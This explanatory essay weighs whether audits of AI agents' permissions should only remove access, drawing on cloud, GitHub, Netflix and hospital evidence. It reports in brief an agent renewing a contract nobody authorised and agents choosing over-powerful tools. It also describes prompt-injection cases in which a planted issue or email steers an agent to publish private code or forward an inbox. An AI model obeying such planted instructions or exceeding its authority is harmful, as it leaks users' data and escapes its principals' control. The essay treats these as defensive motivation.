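# Should AI agents' permissions only ever be tightened after an audit?

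## What permissions an agent holds, and three meanings of a one-way rule

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. It needs enough permissions to do its work, but with too many it can do a great deal of damage, so somebody has to decide which ones to grant, how long to leave them in place and what to do about them at the next audit. Audits usually look for permissions to remove, and it is less settled whether they should also be able to restore or add them.

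*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant whose user has connected it to GitHub, the website where programmers store and share code. The connection uses a "classic" personal access token, a string of characters that works in place of a password. The token has a broad setting named "repo", which lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository (a project's store of code) that the user can reach. The assistant's current task is to summarise the open issues, meaning the reported bugs and requests, of one repository. It needs only two read-only tools on that repository to do this.

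Even a single programmer's agent can hold far more permissions than its task uses. In a worked example by Parkinson and colleagues, the user has 50 repositories and the task uses two combinations of tool and repository. If every tool applied to every repository, the agent would hold 2,000 such combinations, 800 of which could change something.

### Permissions, credentials and standing access

A permission is an allowed operation on a particular resource. Reading a repository's issues is one permission, and writing its code is another. Parkinson and colleagues distinguish permissions from grants, which are the decisions that confer them, and from credentials, which let an agent exercise them. The token is a credential. According to GitHub's documentation, a token can do whatever its owner can do, within the limits the owner set for it. So if the user joins another GitHub organisation that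 does not block classic tokens, the assistant's access can grow even though nobody has granted it anything.

Holding a valid credential also differs from having authority for a given act. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, separate authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether the request may proceed. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that finds a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep the invoices moving. The vendor and the amount may both fall within the agent's limits, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. A review of the agent's permissions might find nothing wrong, because such a review examines which operations the surrounding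 systems will let the agent perform. The rules discussed here all concern those permitted operations.

A standing permission is one that an agent holds until someone removes it, whether or not the agent uses it. GitHub's classic tokens can carry standing permissions indefinitely. When GitHub (2022) introduced a narrower kind of token, it wrote that classic tokens "are allowed to live forever". GitHub does delete a token that nobody has used for a year, but using any one of a token's permissions keeps all of them active. An assistant that reads issues every morning therefore keeps any write access its token carries, even if it never uses that access. The alternative to a standing permission is a lease, which lasts for a fixed time or step and then ends automatically. An agent's baseline is the set of permissions it holds when it has no lease or other special grant.

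The obvious remedy for the assistant is a narrower, "fine-grained" GitHub token with read access to the one repository, which would be enough for today's task. But people who choose the broad token are not always being careless. Parkinson and colleagues point out that the user's next task, fixing a failing build, needs permission to write code, and the task after that may need another repository. Fine-grained tokens also have gaps that GitHub has yet to close. For instance, they do not let a user contribute to public projects where the user is not a member, or work across several organisations at once.

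### Least privilege and audits

The broad token violates the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), held that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that fewer privileges limit the damage from an accident or error and leave fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. Their wording also sets a lower limit, since a program must have enough privileges to complete the job.

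Another reason to limit an agent's permissions is that it may act on text written by strangers. An instruction hidden in a public issue can steer the coding assistant into collecting its user's private code and publishing it. This attack is called prompt injection, and the classic token grants all the access required. If the token could only read a single public repository, the assistant would have no private code to collect.

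An audit, or access review, compares the permissions an agent or person holds with those it uses or needs. If *H* is the set of permissions held and *N* is the set needed, the excess is the permissions in *H* but not in *N*, and the shortfall is those in *N* but not in *H*. An auditor with both lists could find either, but the list of needs is hard to obtain, and auditors commonly rely on records of use instead.

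The main American catalogue of security controls, NIST Special Publication 800-53, does not clearly limit an audit to removing privileges. Under its control on privilege review, listed in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, organisations must review privileges to validate the need for them, then "reassign or remove" them where necessary. Reassigning could include giving a privilege to an account that lacks it. But the review starts from privileges that somebody already holds, so an auditor could follow it faithfully without ever asking which privileges are missing.

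### Three rules that share a name

People call at least three different rules "one-way", and an argument for one of them may do nothing for the others.

One version of the rule applies within a single task, during which permissions may shrink but not grow. *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's description of a design from the internet company Cloudflare, includes such a mechanism, called the Trust Ratchet. A permission removed during a task can return only in a newly authorised task. The same design has a separate review of past runs, which may propose that future tasks of the same type start with fewer permissions or with more. One can consistently hold that nothing should widen an agent's permissions during a task and that an audit should be free to widen them afterwards.

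The tighten-only rule, which is the main question here, governs the audits themselves. An audit may remove permissions but may never add or restore them, for as long as the agent exists. If the agent starts with the set *H*₀ and holds *H*ₖ after *k* audits, then

*H*₀ ⊇ *H*₁ ⊇ *H*₂ ⊇ …

where ⊇ means that each set contains the next. A within-task rule produces the same kind of sequence but starts afresh with every task. Here there is no fresh start, so the agent's lifespan matters a good deal. According to Microsoft (2026), most real deployments keep an agent's identity stable and grant extra privileges for particular workflows on top of it. A company that instead retired its agent after every job and set up a new one with a full set of permissions would obey the tighten-only rule to the letter and feel almost none of its effects.

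Google's cloud computing service already applies a similar rule in a tool that reviews roles, which are bundles of permissions. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* explains that the tool may recommend revoking a role or replacing it with a better fit, but never recommends a change that increases access, except for service agents (accounts that Google's own services use). The rule limits only what the audit recommends, so an administrator can still add a permission by some other route. How burdensome a tighten-only rule is depends heavily on whether such a route exists and how long it takes, and a rule with no other route would be much harsher than Google's.

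Under the remaining rule, permissions narrow automatically but widen only with approval. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent whose user asks it to carry out a to-do list in an email. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list calls for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the workplace chat service Slack, so a language model that maintains the agent's policy proposes adding three tools. This would widen the policy, so it waits for approval. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to messages addressed to that name, and this change takes effect at once. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. The model may be fooled into proposing permission to send email, but that would also widen the policy and so needs approval. A logic solver classifies each change by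 checking whether the old policy already allowed every action that the new one allows, so the classification does not depend on the model's judgement.

Shi and colleagues let the operator choose the approver, and the procedure's effect depends on that choice. If the approver refuses every request, permissions can only shrink, which makes the procedure a within-task rule, while an approver that grants every request leaves the agent unrestrained.

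Audits can also either add or remove permissions. Under the proposal from Parkinson and colleagues, an audit counts how often an agent has had to lease a permission outside its baseline. If the agent has leased the same one in at least *θ* of its last *n* tasks, where the operator sets both numbers, the owner receives a proposal to add it to the baseline. The audit also generates proposals to remove unused baseline permissions. A proposal to add a permission only opens a review, because frequent use is evidence that the agent needs the permission but does not show that holding it permanently is safe. This is the real alternative to a tighten-only rule, and it is much stricter than letting agents accumulate whatever they ask for.

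### Privilege creep and ratchets

Without any audit, permissions tend to accumulate. Privilege creep is the build-up of permissions that were once justified but are no longer needed, and Microsoft describes how it happens to agents. A team gives an agent a broad read-only role because the job looks read-only. The job then grows to include fixing the problems the agent finds, so the agent needs write access, and the team grants wider access than it intended. Another team grants administrator rights to get a trial running and never trims them. Temporary access becomes permanent in practice if it has no expiry date.

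An agent can get broad access this way without anyone deciding that it should. People complain when a missing permission stops their work, but excess permissions don't interrupt anything. Silverlock adds that the people who set policies may grant too much just to avoid support tickets.

A ratchet is a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn only one way. In discussions of agent permissions, the word is used for both directions. Cloudflare's Trust Ratchet moves towards fewer permissions. tianpan.co's *The Read-Only Ratchet* (2026) describes a scheme that moves towards more, in which an agent starts with read-only access and earns wider access through a clean record. An agent that misbehaves drops back a level, so the scheme is not strictly one-way. Privilege creep also works like a ratchet towards more permissions, though nobody designed it, and a tighten-only rule counters it by allowing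 only reductions.

There is a respectable argument for only tightening permissions after an audit. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a mistake in a mechanism for granting access tends to refuse permission, which people detect quickly. A mistake in a mechanism for excluding access tends to let someone in, and may go unnoticed in normal use. By the same reasoning, an audit that leans towards removal will make mistakes that people notice. But noticing a mistake is only useful if somebody can correct it, and if the rule forbids an audit to restore a permission the agent needs, the permission has to be restored some other way. Saltzer and Schroeder also cautioned that withdrawing access immediately may severely disrupt a user, and they offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

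### What evidence would bear on the question

The benefit of a tighten-only rule depends on how much excess access audits remove. If reviewers approve most of what they see, the rule changes little, because it restricts what an audit may do but doesn't make reviewers thorough. A useful measurement would compare an agent's permissions before and after an audit with what its work required. It would give more weight to permissions that allow serious harm, since removing 500 harmless read permissions may matter less than removing one that lets the agent delete a database.

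But audits also remove needed access by mistake, because records of use are an imperfect guide to need. If the coding assistant spends three months summarising issues, its write access will look unnecessary until a build fails and the assistant needs that access to fix it. Silverlock makes the same point about permissions that cover a rare recovery path. Google Cloud designs its tool never to recommend a role that omits permissions used in the previous 90 days, but still cannot guarantee that following a recommendation will not cut somebody off from a resource they need. The rate of such mistakes matters under any rule, but under a tighten-only rule the time it takes to undo them matters too.

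The hardest evidence to collect is about what people and agents do when a system refuses them. A person may request access and wait, or may find a workaround, such as sharing a password or switching off prompts. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users towards less governed alternatives. If the coding assistant lost write access, its user could create a new classic token and connect the assistant with it in a few minutes, unless the organisation blocks classic tokens. The audit would then show a reduction even though the agent could do as much as before, or more. An agent that is refused may stop and report the refusal, or it may try another tool that gets the same result.

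Rules that allow widening also have a weakness here, because someone has to answer the requests. People who answer many requests pay less attention to them, which is called approval fatigue. An approver who has stopped reading the requests gives little more protection than approving everything automatically.

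## How access builds up in companies and what access reviews remove

Most of the evidence on excess permissions concerns employees and conventional software, because companies have given access to both for much longer than they have run agents. This evidence is still relevant to agents, because many of them work through accounts and roles created for people or programs.

*Identifying & Reducing Permission Explosion in AWS* (Moolrajani, 2023) describes how access built up at Motive, which makes software for vehicle fleets. When the company had about 50 engineers, they worked on everything, and a handful of team roles gave them access to nearly everything. The company grew to 500 engineers with narrower jobs, but teams kept using the old roles, which already let them do their work. Access also grew when someone asked for a permission for a one-off task and it became permanent for everyone who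 shared the role.

### How much access goes unused

Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), which Parkinson and colleagues cite, found that identities use only 1% of their permissions. An identity is any account, whether a person or a program uses it. The report draws on more than 500 risk assessments across the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. More than 60% of the identities had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days, and more than half were "super admins", with every permission on every resource. The clouds offered over 40,000 permissions between them, so an administrator who held them all would have to use 400 to reach 1%, and few jobs involve that many.

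Microsoft has published similar figures for other years, but they don't form a trend. Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) found that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions, based on assessments of over 150 organisations. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024) covers 209 million identities and puts the share of permissions used at 2%. By then the number of permissions had reached 51,000, up 22% in a year. If a role covers everything a cloud offers, the share of its permissions in use falls whenever the provider adds a service, even if nobody's work has changed. Microsoft was also selling software to remove the excess permissions it measured.

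Parkinson and colleagues also cite a finding that 99.8% of GitHub workflows are over-privileged, which comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* by Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (August 2022). A workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically, for example to test code whenever someone changes it. The researchers analysed 447,238 workflows in 213,854 repositories and found that nearly all had read-write access to their repository instead of read-only. Some workflows need to write, for example to publish a release, so the figure shows how common the broad setting is more than what access each workflow needs.

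*Beyond the YAML File* (2026) links the excess to GitHub's default permissions. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of the workflows it analysed declared no permissions, so they get whatever the default allows. The excess was there from the first day, so this is not really privilege creep. For many of these workflows, an audit would be the first time anyone considered what access they should have.

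Oso's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in business applications. Oso sells authorisation software and worked with Cyera, a data-security company. Over 90 days, workers used 4% of the permissions they held. Much of the rest belonged to people who never touched the application, and workers who used any permission at all used 17% of theirs. Auditors will rarely hurt anyone by closing an account that its owner has never opened, but they are likely to make mistakes when they trim the permissions of somebody who works in the system every day.

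Oso defines use generously, so a worker who may read documents and opens one has used that permission in full, however many others they could open. When Oso counted individual records instead, it found that workers had opened 9% of the sensitive data they could reach. Nearly a third of workers could modify or delete sensitive data, which is probably a better guide to the danger than the 96%. Oso acknowledges that the companies it sampled already invest in tools for managing access, so other companies may well do worse.

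These figures mostly describe what accounts did or how someone had configured them. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) came closer to measuring which permissions were needed by reading source code. They studied 789 open-source applications built for AWS Lambda, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that runs small functions on demand. Their tool lists every call the code makes to a cloud service, looks up the permission each call requires, and subtracts those permissions from the ones the developer granted. On average, the applications held 418.75 permissions and required 1.55.

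But more than half of the applications had no excess. Much of the average excess came from wildcards, which are asterisks that stand for every operation of a service, or every operation in AWS. A single wildcard for the storage service S3 grants 106 operations. Sharing policies between functions also increased the excess. Applications whose functions all used one policy held about 96 times the permissions they needed, compared with 3.6 times where each function had its own. In 18.8% of the applications, the excess included permissions that an attacker could use to gain further access.

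### Why an unused permission may still be needed

An advantage of reading a program's code is that it shows which permissions a rarely used recovery routine needs, even if the routine has not run for years. This doesn't work well for agents, because the model chooses its tool calls as it goes. Auditors have to fall back on records of use.

Those records cover a limited period, commonly 90 days. If a job that needs a particular permission comes up at random, four times a year on average, the chance that it won't come up in a given 90-day window is about 37%. For a job that comes up once a year on average, the chance is about 78%. An auditor who removes everything unused in the window may therefore remove many permissions that someone will want later. Oso's data show only what people used over 90 days, so they can't test its suggestion that companies can eliminate dormant access "without disrupting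 normal operations". Testing that would require tracking what people needed after the access was removed.

Moolrajani went beyond unused permissions at Motive. One quality-testing role started with 763 permissions. Removing those for types of resource that nobody used brought it to 618, and removing the other unused permissions brought it to 476. Moolrajani then removed 190 more that somebody had used at least once, leaving 286. The choice depended on a score for each permission:

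utilisation = (median days used ÷ total days) × (users who used it ÷ all users)

A permission that every engineer in the role used on four days out of 90 would score about 4%, which is low enough for removal. One that a single engineer relied on during emergencies would score even lower. Moolrajani's slides detail the reductions but do not give the number of engineers who had to ask for a permission back.

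The logs can also be incomplete. Security Boulevard's *least privilege automated and gift wrapped for you* (2021) warned that AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, did not record many actions, so a policy based on it could leave out vital permissions. An auditor working from such a log would wrongly treat a permission as unused if its use had not been recorded.

The fact that an agent uses a permission also doesn't prove that it needs it. Parkinson and colleagues cite an experiment with 11 AI agents across 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases. If an agent habitually uses an administrator's tool to read a file, its usage record will look like a good reason to keep the administrator's access. An audit based on use would then preserve the agent's most dangerous permission and perhaps remove the narrower one that would have been enough.

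### How an access review works

In a conventional access review, software lists accounts and their permissions and sends each part of the list to someone who should know the work, usually a manager or the owner of a system. This reviewer marks each entry to keep or remove. An administrator or another program then makes the changes, and the company keeps the record for its regulators or outside auditors.

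The weak point in an access review is the reviewer. An opinion article in SecurityWeek describes business managers who get repeated software reminders until they finish their reviews. Some companies disable the "select all" button so that approving everything takes longer. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* reports that reviewers revoke very little access and attributes this to the reviews' poor usability.

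Better usability would not be enough if reviewers lack the knowledge to decide. *To authorize or not authorize* (2014) reports interviews with IT professionals about how organisations review access. The difficulties included the scale and technical complexity of the task, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases. The paper concludes that a reviewer has to understand the users, their jobs, their access rights and the history of the access policy. A list of permission names supplies only part of this. For example, a manager may know a colleague's job well but not know whether it involves a permission called "dynamodb:UpdateItem".

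A reviewer who can't tell whether someone needs a permission has an incentive to leave it in place, because people complain about missing access but not about having too much.

Researchers have had some success in changing this behaviour. The interview team built an interface called AuthzMap and compared it with two existing designs. *Improving Access Review with AuthzMap*, from LERSSE, the university laboratory that led the research, reports that AuthzMap made reviews more efficient in most scenarios. For *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, researchers interviewed ten experts and then changed the default choice in a study with 102 people. The new default significantly changed how participants revoked access, saved time and reduced stress.

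The result is encouraging, but it also suggests that many decisions aren't based on firm knowledge of what the user needs. A reviewer who accepts a preselected "remove" may understand the permission no better than one who accepts a preselected "keep". Removing access by default seems sensible when it is easy to restore, because people will ask for what they miss. Under a tighten-only rule, access removed through inattention would be lost permanently.

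### Automatic removal at Netflix

Netflix took most of these decisions away from reviewers. Its security team built Repokid, a tool that removes unused permissions from applications running on AWS. Travis McPeak, the engineer behind it, said in *Interview with Travis McPeak* (Farrow, 2018) that security teams in many organisations seem to have only two options for each application: review it by hand if it is important enough, or ignore it.

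When a developer creates an application, Netflix's deployment tool gives it a role with a deliberately generous set of standard permissions that the security team considers benign. Bengtson and McPeak, in *Reducing Risk of Credential Compromise @Netflix*, estimated that this set covers 90 to 95% of cases. Unusual or potentially dangerous permissions require manual review.

Netflix then watches what the application does, using two sources of AWS data. tl;dr sec's *Netflix’s Layered Approach to Reducing Risk of Credential Compromise* explains that Access Advisor shows whether an application has used a given service within a set period, and CloudTrail shows which actions it called and when. According to the instructions for Netflix's *Repokid*, the tool skips any role less than 90 days old by default, and if an operator schedules a removal, the role becomes eligible seven days later. Netflix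 told developers about changes beforehand and let them opt out. Operators can also exclude a role whose application performs occasional actions that the data may have missed.

When the time comes, Repokid replaces the old policy with a new one that leaves out the unused permissions. It keeps a copy of each version, so an operator can restore an earlier one with a single command. An application that nobody uses any more eventually loses all its permissions, which limits what an attacker could do with old, unpatched software.

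McPeak told Farrow that the approach eventually produces "perfect least-privilege policies", since the application uses every permission that remains. Whether it does depends on how finely the tool measures use. The published version relies on Access Advisor and removes permissions for whole services that an application doesn't use. An application that reads files from S3 could therefore keep its permission to delete them. An operator can use Repokid to find and remove one dangerous permission across many roles, but someone has to identify that permission first.

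### What broke, and how Netflix restored it

Netflix's engineers acknowledged that their method could break things but didn't say how often it did. McPeak told Farrow that it fails for applications that need a permission only infrequently. The security team excluded these applications, which were relatively few, and reviewed them by hand. McPeak also expected Netflix to break something eventually, and said the team could fix it "with the push of a button" by returning to an earlier set of permissions.

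In their later talk, Bengtson and McPeak admitted that they had inconvenienced some developers. Another part of the talk suggests how ordinary this was. Bengtson said that access-denied errors are mostly noise and a poor sign of an attack, since they can have innocent causes, such as Repokid having removed a permission "that's only used seldomly".

A developer who wanted a permission back, or a new one, needed only a quick conversation with the security team instead of the manual review that Netflix used to require. McPeak reasoned that a developer who asks for a permission will either use it or lose it automatically. Automatic removal made granting a permission less risky, and quick restoration limited the harm from a mistaken removal. Bengtson said one of the team's first principles was not to take a permission away unless it could easily give it back. Microsoft likewise recommends that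 companies trim permissions based on past activity and grant more on demand.

Rolling back to an earlier policy is also risky because it restores every permission the application held at the time, including those that Repokid was right to remove. Netflix warns that rolling back can be destructive "if not done carefully". Restoring only the missing permission is safer, but someone has to work out which one it is.

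Repokid routinely only removes permissions, but the process around it is close to the opposite of a tighten-only rule. Under such a rule, Netflix could have kept the delays and the removals but not the rollback. It would probably have had to remove far fewer permissions, because each mistake would have left an application broken or pushed its developers towards a workaround.

### Auditing agents' permissions

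Repokid relies on applications doing the same things "day in and day out", as McPeak put it. A general-purpose agent's work changes with each request, so its last 90 days of activity are a weaker guide to what access it will need next.

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* still recommends auditing agents with usage data, but adds periodic reviews by people. Software should analyse every agent's role and flag permissions with no recorded use, and a team should work through the findings each week, starting with the most serious. Reviewers can consider information missing from the logs, such as whether an agent will need an unused permission for upcoming work. They should review agents that can write to production data more often than agents that only provide information. AWS warns against reviewing permissions only once a year or only after an incident.

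Netflix relied on recovering quickly from mistaken removals, whereas AWS's guidance puts more effort into preventing them. The guidance doesn't forbid adding permissions, but none of its steps involves checking whether an agent lacks a permission it needs or restoring one that a review removed by mistake. A team that followed it closely would mostly remove permissions. Research at AWS has a similar focus. In *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues present a method that takes an existing policy and generates a more restrictive one. They recognise that the permissions an application requires change over time, but their method doesn't add access when it requires more.

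Many companies may not have the records that this kind of audit depends on. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In it, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The survey also found that 70% let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a company that sells security software, says in the article that companies plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better but rarely reach that point.

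Respondents also named their two main controls for AI. About a quarter chose defining what an agent may do, making it the least chosen option. Three in four organisations had seen at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year, but the survey doesn't show how many of those an access review would have prevented.

In another vendor's survey of 205 respondents, the incident rate was 76% among companies with over-privileged AI and 17% among the rest. The gap is probably too wide to be chance unless one of the groups was tiny, and excess permissions plausibly cause some incidents. But a company that has had an incident is more likely to look for excess permissions and find them, and companies that use agents heavily may have more of both. The survey therefore can't show how far the incident rate would fall if a company cut its agents' permissions. A company with many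 agents could find out more by cutting the permissions of a randomly chosen half, then counting the incidents and failed tasks in each group.

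## What people do when access is cut too far

Counting failed tasks would miss part of the harm of cutting access too far, because people who lose access they need often get the work done anyway. A system administrator, who runs the organisation's servers and accounts, may restore the access in a hurry, or the person may find a workaround. System administrators are a good source of evidence about hurried repairs, and hospitals are a good source about workarounds.

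### How administrators repair a refusal

Xu and colleagues (2017), in *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?*, studied what administrators do when a system refuses a legitimate user. The cases came from online forums and mailing lists, according to Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023), in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*. In 38.1% of the cases, the fix granted more access than the problem required and created a security vulnerability.

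The true rate across all repairs may well be lower, because administrators who already know the answer don't need to ask a forum, so these cases were probably harder than average. The refusals also had many causes, and an audit would be only one of them. Later papers differ on what the percentage counts. Shen and colleagues describe it as a share of problems, while Xiang, Wu and colleagues, in *Towards Continuous Access Control Validation and Forensics* (2019), describe it as a share of the changes administrators made.

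Xu and colleagues traced many of the bad repairs to trial and error. An administrator changes a setting, checks whether the user can get in and, if not, changes another. The process ends when the user gets in, and nothing requires the administrator to check who else now has access. Xu and colleagues argued that administrators work this way largely because the software gives them too little information about the refusal.

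Shen and colleagues give the example of a user who could not download a video from a file server called Vsftpd. The log recorded only "Permission denied". The administrator gave everyone full permissions on the file, then let all users log in to the server. Neither change helped, because the cause was a setting called "deny_file", which blocked files whose names matched a certain pattern. Unless the administrator remembered to undo these changes, the server would be more exposed than before.

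Such unhelpful logs are common. Shen and colleagues examined five widely used server programs and found that, depending on the program, 14.1% to 64.7% of the places in the code that refuse access log nothing by default. The messages that do exist often leave out who was refused or what they were trying to do. For example, the database PostgreSQL has 12 different privileges, but its message may name the table involved without naming the missing privilege. An administrator who can't tell which privilege is missing can still resolve the complaint by granting all of them.

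The researchers then built a tool that adds the missing details to log messages, and tested it with 32 administrators on six real problems. Administrators who saw the original messages made 27 insecure repairs, while those who saw the improved messages made one and diagnosed the problems 64.2% faster on average. The researchers were testing their own tool, but a difference this large suggests that missing information, rather than simple carelessness, caused most of the excess access.

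### How a removed permission can come back larger

*Multiview* (2023), another paper by Shen, Shan and Zhou, describes a student volunteer, Alice, who needs to read one year's applications to a university. The web server lets only staff open the folder. The narrowest fix is a new rule that gives Alice access to that year's folder. But it is easier to let her read every year's applications, or to add her to the staff group, which also gives her all the other access staff have.

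The researchers gave participants a problem like this one. Four of the ten who worked without the researchers' diagnostic tool added the student to the group of admissions officers, whose members could also open financial records. Across five problems and 20 participants, 44% of the repairs made without the tool were insecure, compared with 2% of those made with it. The tool lists several possible repairs and shows what access each would grant.

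Administrators can also find dangerous advice online. In one forum discussion about the Apache web server denying access, the answer with the most votes was to switch off Apache's access control completely.

If an audit had removed Alice's access to the one folder, a repair like these would leave her with more access than before the audit. Suppose an audit removes 100 permissions and five turn out to be needed. If administrators repaired those five as badly as the administrators in Xu's sample did, about two of the repairs would grant too much access. The audit could still be worthwhile, since 95 unneeded permissions are gone. But if one of the two bad repairs opened a folder of personal records to everyone, the harm could easily outweigh the benefit of the 95 removals.

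Excess access can also last a long time because nobody complains about it. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (Shen, 2023) gives the example of the bank Capital One, which discovered a breach affecting more than 100 million people four months after the mistake that allowed it.

A later audit based on usage records would probably miss the excess too, because Alice would now be reading applications as a member of the admissions group.

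Much of this is avoidable if the administrator knows that an audit caused the refusal and has a record of what it removed. The administrator then has little to diagnose and can restore that one permission. A tighten-only rule with no other way to restore access would prevent this. The administrator would have to leave the user without access or find a different permission with the same effect, which could easily be broader.

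### Workarounds in hospitals

Clinicians who can't get into a system may have a patient waiting, which gives them a strong reason not to wait for an administrator. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues (2015) interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers and spoke to 19 security experts, IT staff and managers. They also shadowed clinicians and collected reports from medical discussion lists.

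Researchers found passwords written down in hospital after hospital. Whole units shared a password for a medical device and taped it to the machine. In some emergency departments, staff had written the code for a locked supply room on its door so that no colleague would be stuck outside during an emergency.

Staff also kept sessions open. At one hospital, clinicians put polystyrene cups over the sensors that logged them out when they walked away. At another, the most junior member of the team had to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard. One physician said a dictation system logged users out after five minutes and that logging back in took a minute. The physician estimated that logging in took almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day.

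Most of these examples concern proving who you are, so they are only indirect evidence about permissions. But Koppel and colleagues also describe permissions that don't fit the work. Trainee doctors change departments every 30 days, and a colleague may ask a trainee about a former patient whose record the trainee can no longer open. An infectious-disease specialist who sits on a committee on medication errors also needs access to the pharmacy's system. An audit that compared either doctor's permissions with their job title would probably remove access they need.

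The study can't show how common any of this is. Koppel and colleagues call workarounds the norm, but they don't report what percentage of staff share passwords or how many times a day they do it. They also didn't compare hospitals with stricter and looser rules, so it is unclear how many workarounds a given cut in access would cause.

Workarounds also spoil the records that later audits depend on. If a trainee reads a former patient's record through a consultant's login, the log will show the consultant using that access and the trainee not using theirs. An auditor might then keep permissions that the consultant never uses personally and remove more of the trainee's. The trainee would have to borrow the login more often, and the next audit would rely on less accurate logs.

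### Break-glass access

Some hospitals let clinicians override the system when it denies them access, usually after giving a reason. The system records the override, and somebody reviews it afterwards. This is called break-glass access, after the glass panel over a fire alarm. It would let a trainee open a former patient's record immediately without borrowing a login, and the log would show the trainee's name.

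Break-glass access lets a hospital keep everyone's routine access narrow without making clinicians wait for approval in an emergency. The hospital accepts that some people will see records they shouldn't, and relies on later review to find and deter them. This works better for reading records than for irreversible actions such as deleting a record.

How well the override works depends heavily on how often people use it. A reviewer can look into a few overrides a week, but not thousands a day. If clinicians override refusals constantly, the reviews become a formality and, in effect, everyone has access with an extra click.

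Frequent overrides suggest that a baseline is too narrow, as do the frequent leases that Parkinson and colleagues propose to count. If the same team uses the override for the same kind of record every week, an auditor who can add permissions might correct the baseline. Under a tighten-only rule, the auditor would have to leave the baseline alone or restrict the override too, which would push the team back towards shared passwords.

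### Why people stop complying

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. Their choices depended mainly on how much of a burden compliance would be and what they would gain from it. People put up with a limited amount of effort for security, which the researchers call a compliance budget, and stop complying once they have used it up.

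On this view, the effect of a refusal depends on what else the organisation has asked of staff. Someone who is refused access once a month may fill in the request form, but may borrow a password if the refusal comes after ten logins and a forced password change. Beautement and colleagues recommend that organisations use staff's limited willingness to comply where compliance matters most. An auditor following this advice would concentrate on dangerous permissions rather than use up people's patience over harmless ones.

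The interviews support the general idea of a budget better than any precise version, because they don't provide a unit for measuring the budget or a way to predict when a particular person will use it up.

*“Comply or Die” Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) supports this with a larger set of interviews. It analyses the reasons that 126 employees gave for not complying with security rules, and identifies a perceived conflict between security and productive work. In 2014, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse introduced the term "shadow security" for the unofficial practices that staff invent when they find the official ones unworkable. These employees still care about security, but they replace the official measure with one that they think is good enough and that lets them get on with their work.

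To avoid logging out of a mobile computer, some hospital nurses would hide it, lower its screen, or cover it with a sweater or a large sign bearing their name. A sweater offers some protection against a colleague typing into the wrong patient's record, but none against a determined intruder. The security team may not know about these workarounds, in which case it can't judge whether the protection is adequate.

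The two explanations lead to somewhat different advice. If people have run out of patience, an organisation should ask less of them. If they have invented their own safeguards, it should also find out what those safeguards are, because they show which risks staff take seriously and where the official process fails.

### Stricter enforcement or faster exceptions

A workaround doesn't prove that a rule is too strict. Someone who favours tight permissions could argue that hospitals should enforce their rules better, and some cases support this. One technician used a physician's PIN to create fake patient reports. Physicians have ordered medicines for the wrong patient because a colleague had left another patient's record open.

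Looser permissions wouldn't always help either. Koppel and colleagues found clinicians sharing passwords to read charts that they may all have had permission to read. A faster login would help those clinicians more than wider access would.

Stricter enforcement can cause new problems if the underlying need remains. One hospital's record system did not allow anyone to log in on two computers at once. Nurses who had dressed for surgery while still logged in elsewhere had to take off their gowns or shout for a colleague to log them out. Another hospital required a doctor's thumbprint on every death certificate, but the thumbprint reader recognised only one doctor. That doctor signed all the certificates, whoever had treated the patient, so the control produced false records even though it worked as designed.

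Faster exceptions look more promising, particularly if the organisation can anticipate them. Bauer, Garriss and Reiter (2011), in *Detecting and resolving policy misconfigurations in access-control systems*, used records of past access to predict which permissions people would need, so that administrators could grant them before a refusal got in the way. The method looks for resources that the same people tend to use, and measures how reliable each pattern is:

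confidence = people who used both *A* and *B* ÷ people who used *A*

If 38 of the 40 people who have used a project's test server have also used its bug database, the confidence is 95%. If the other two lack access to the database, they may well need it soon. The method proposes giving them access, and a person decides whether to do so.

This method is in effect an audit for missing permissions, which conventional access reviews rarely look for, but it doesn't look for excess access. Shen notes that a lower confidence threshold finds more of the missing permissions but produces more wrong suggestions, and that old records can cause errors after a policy changes.

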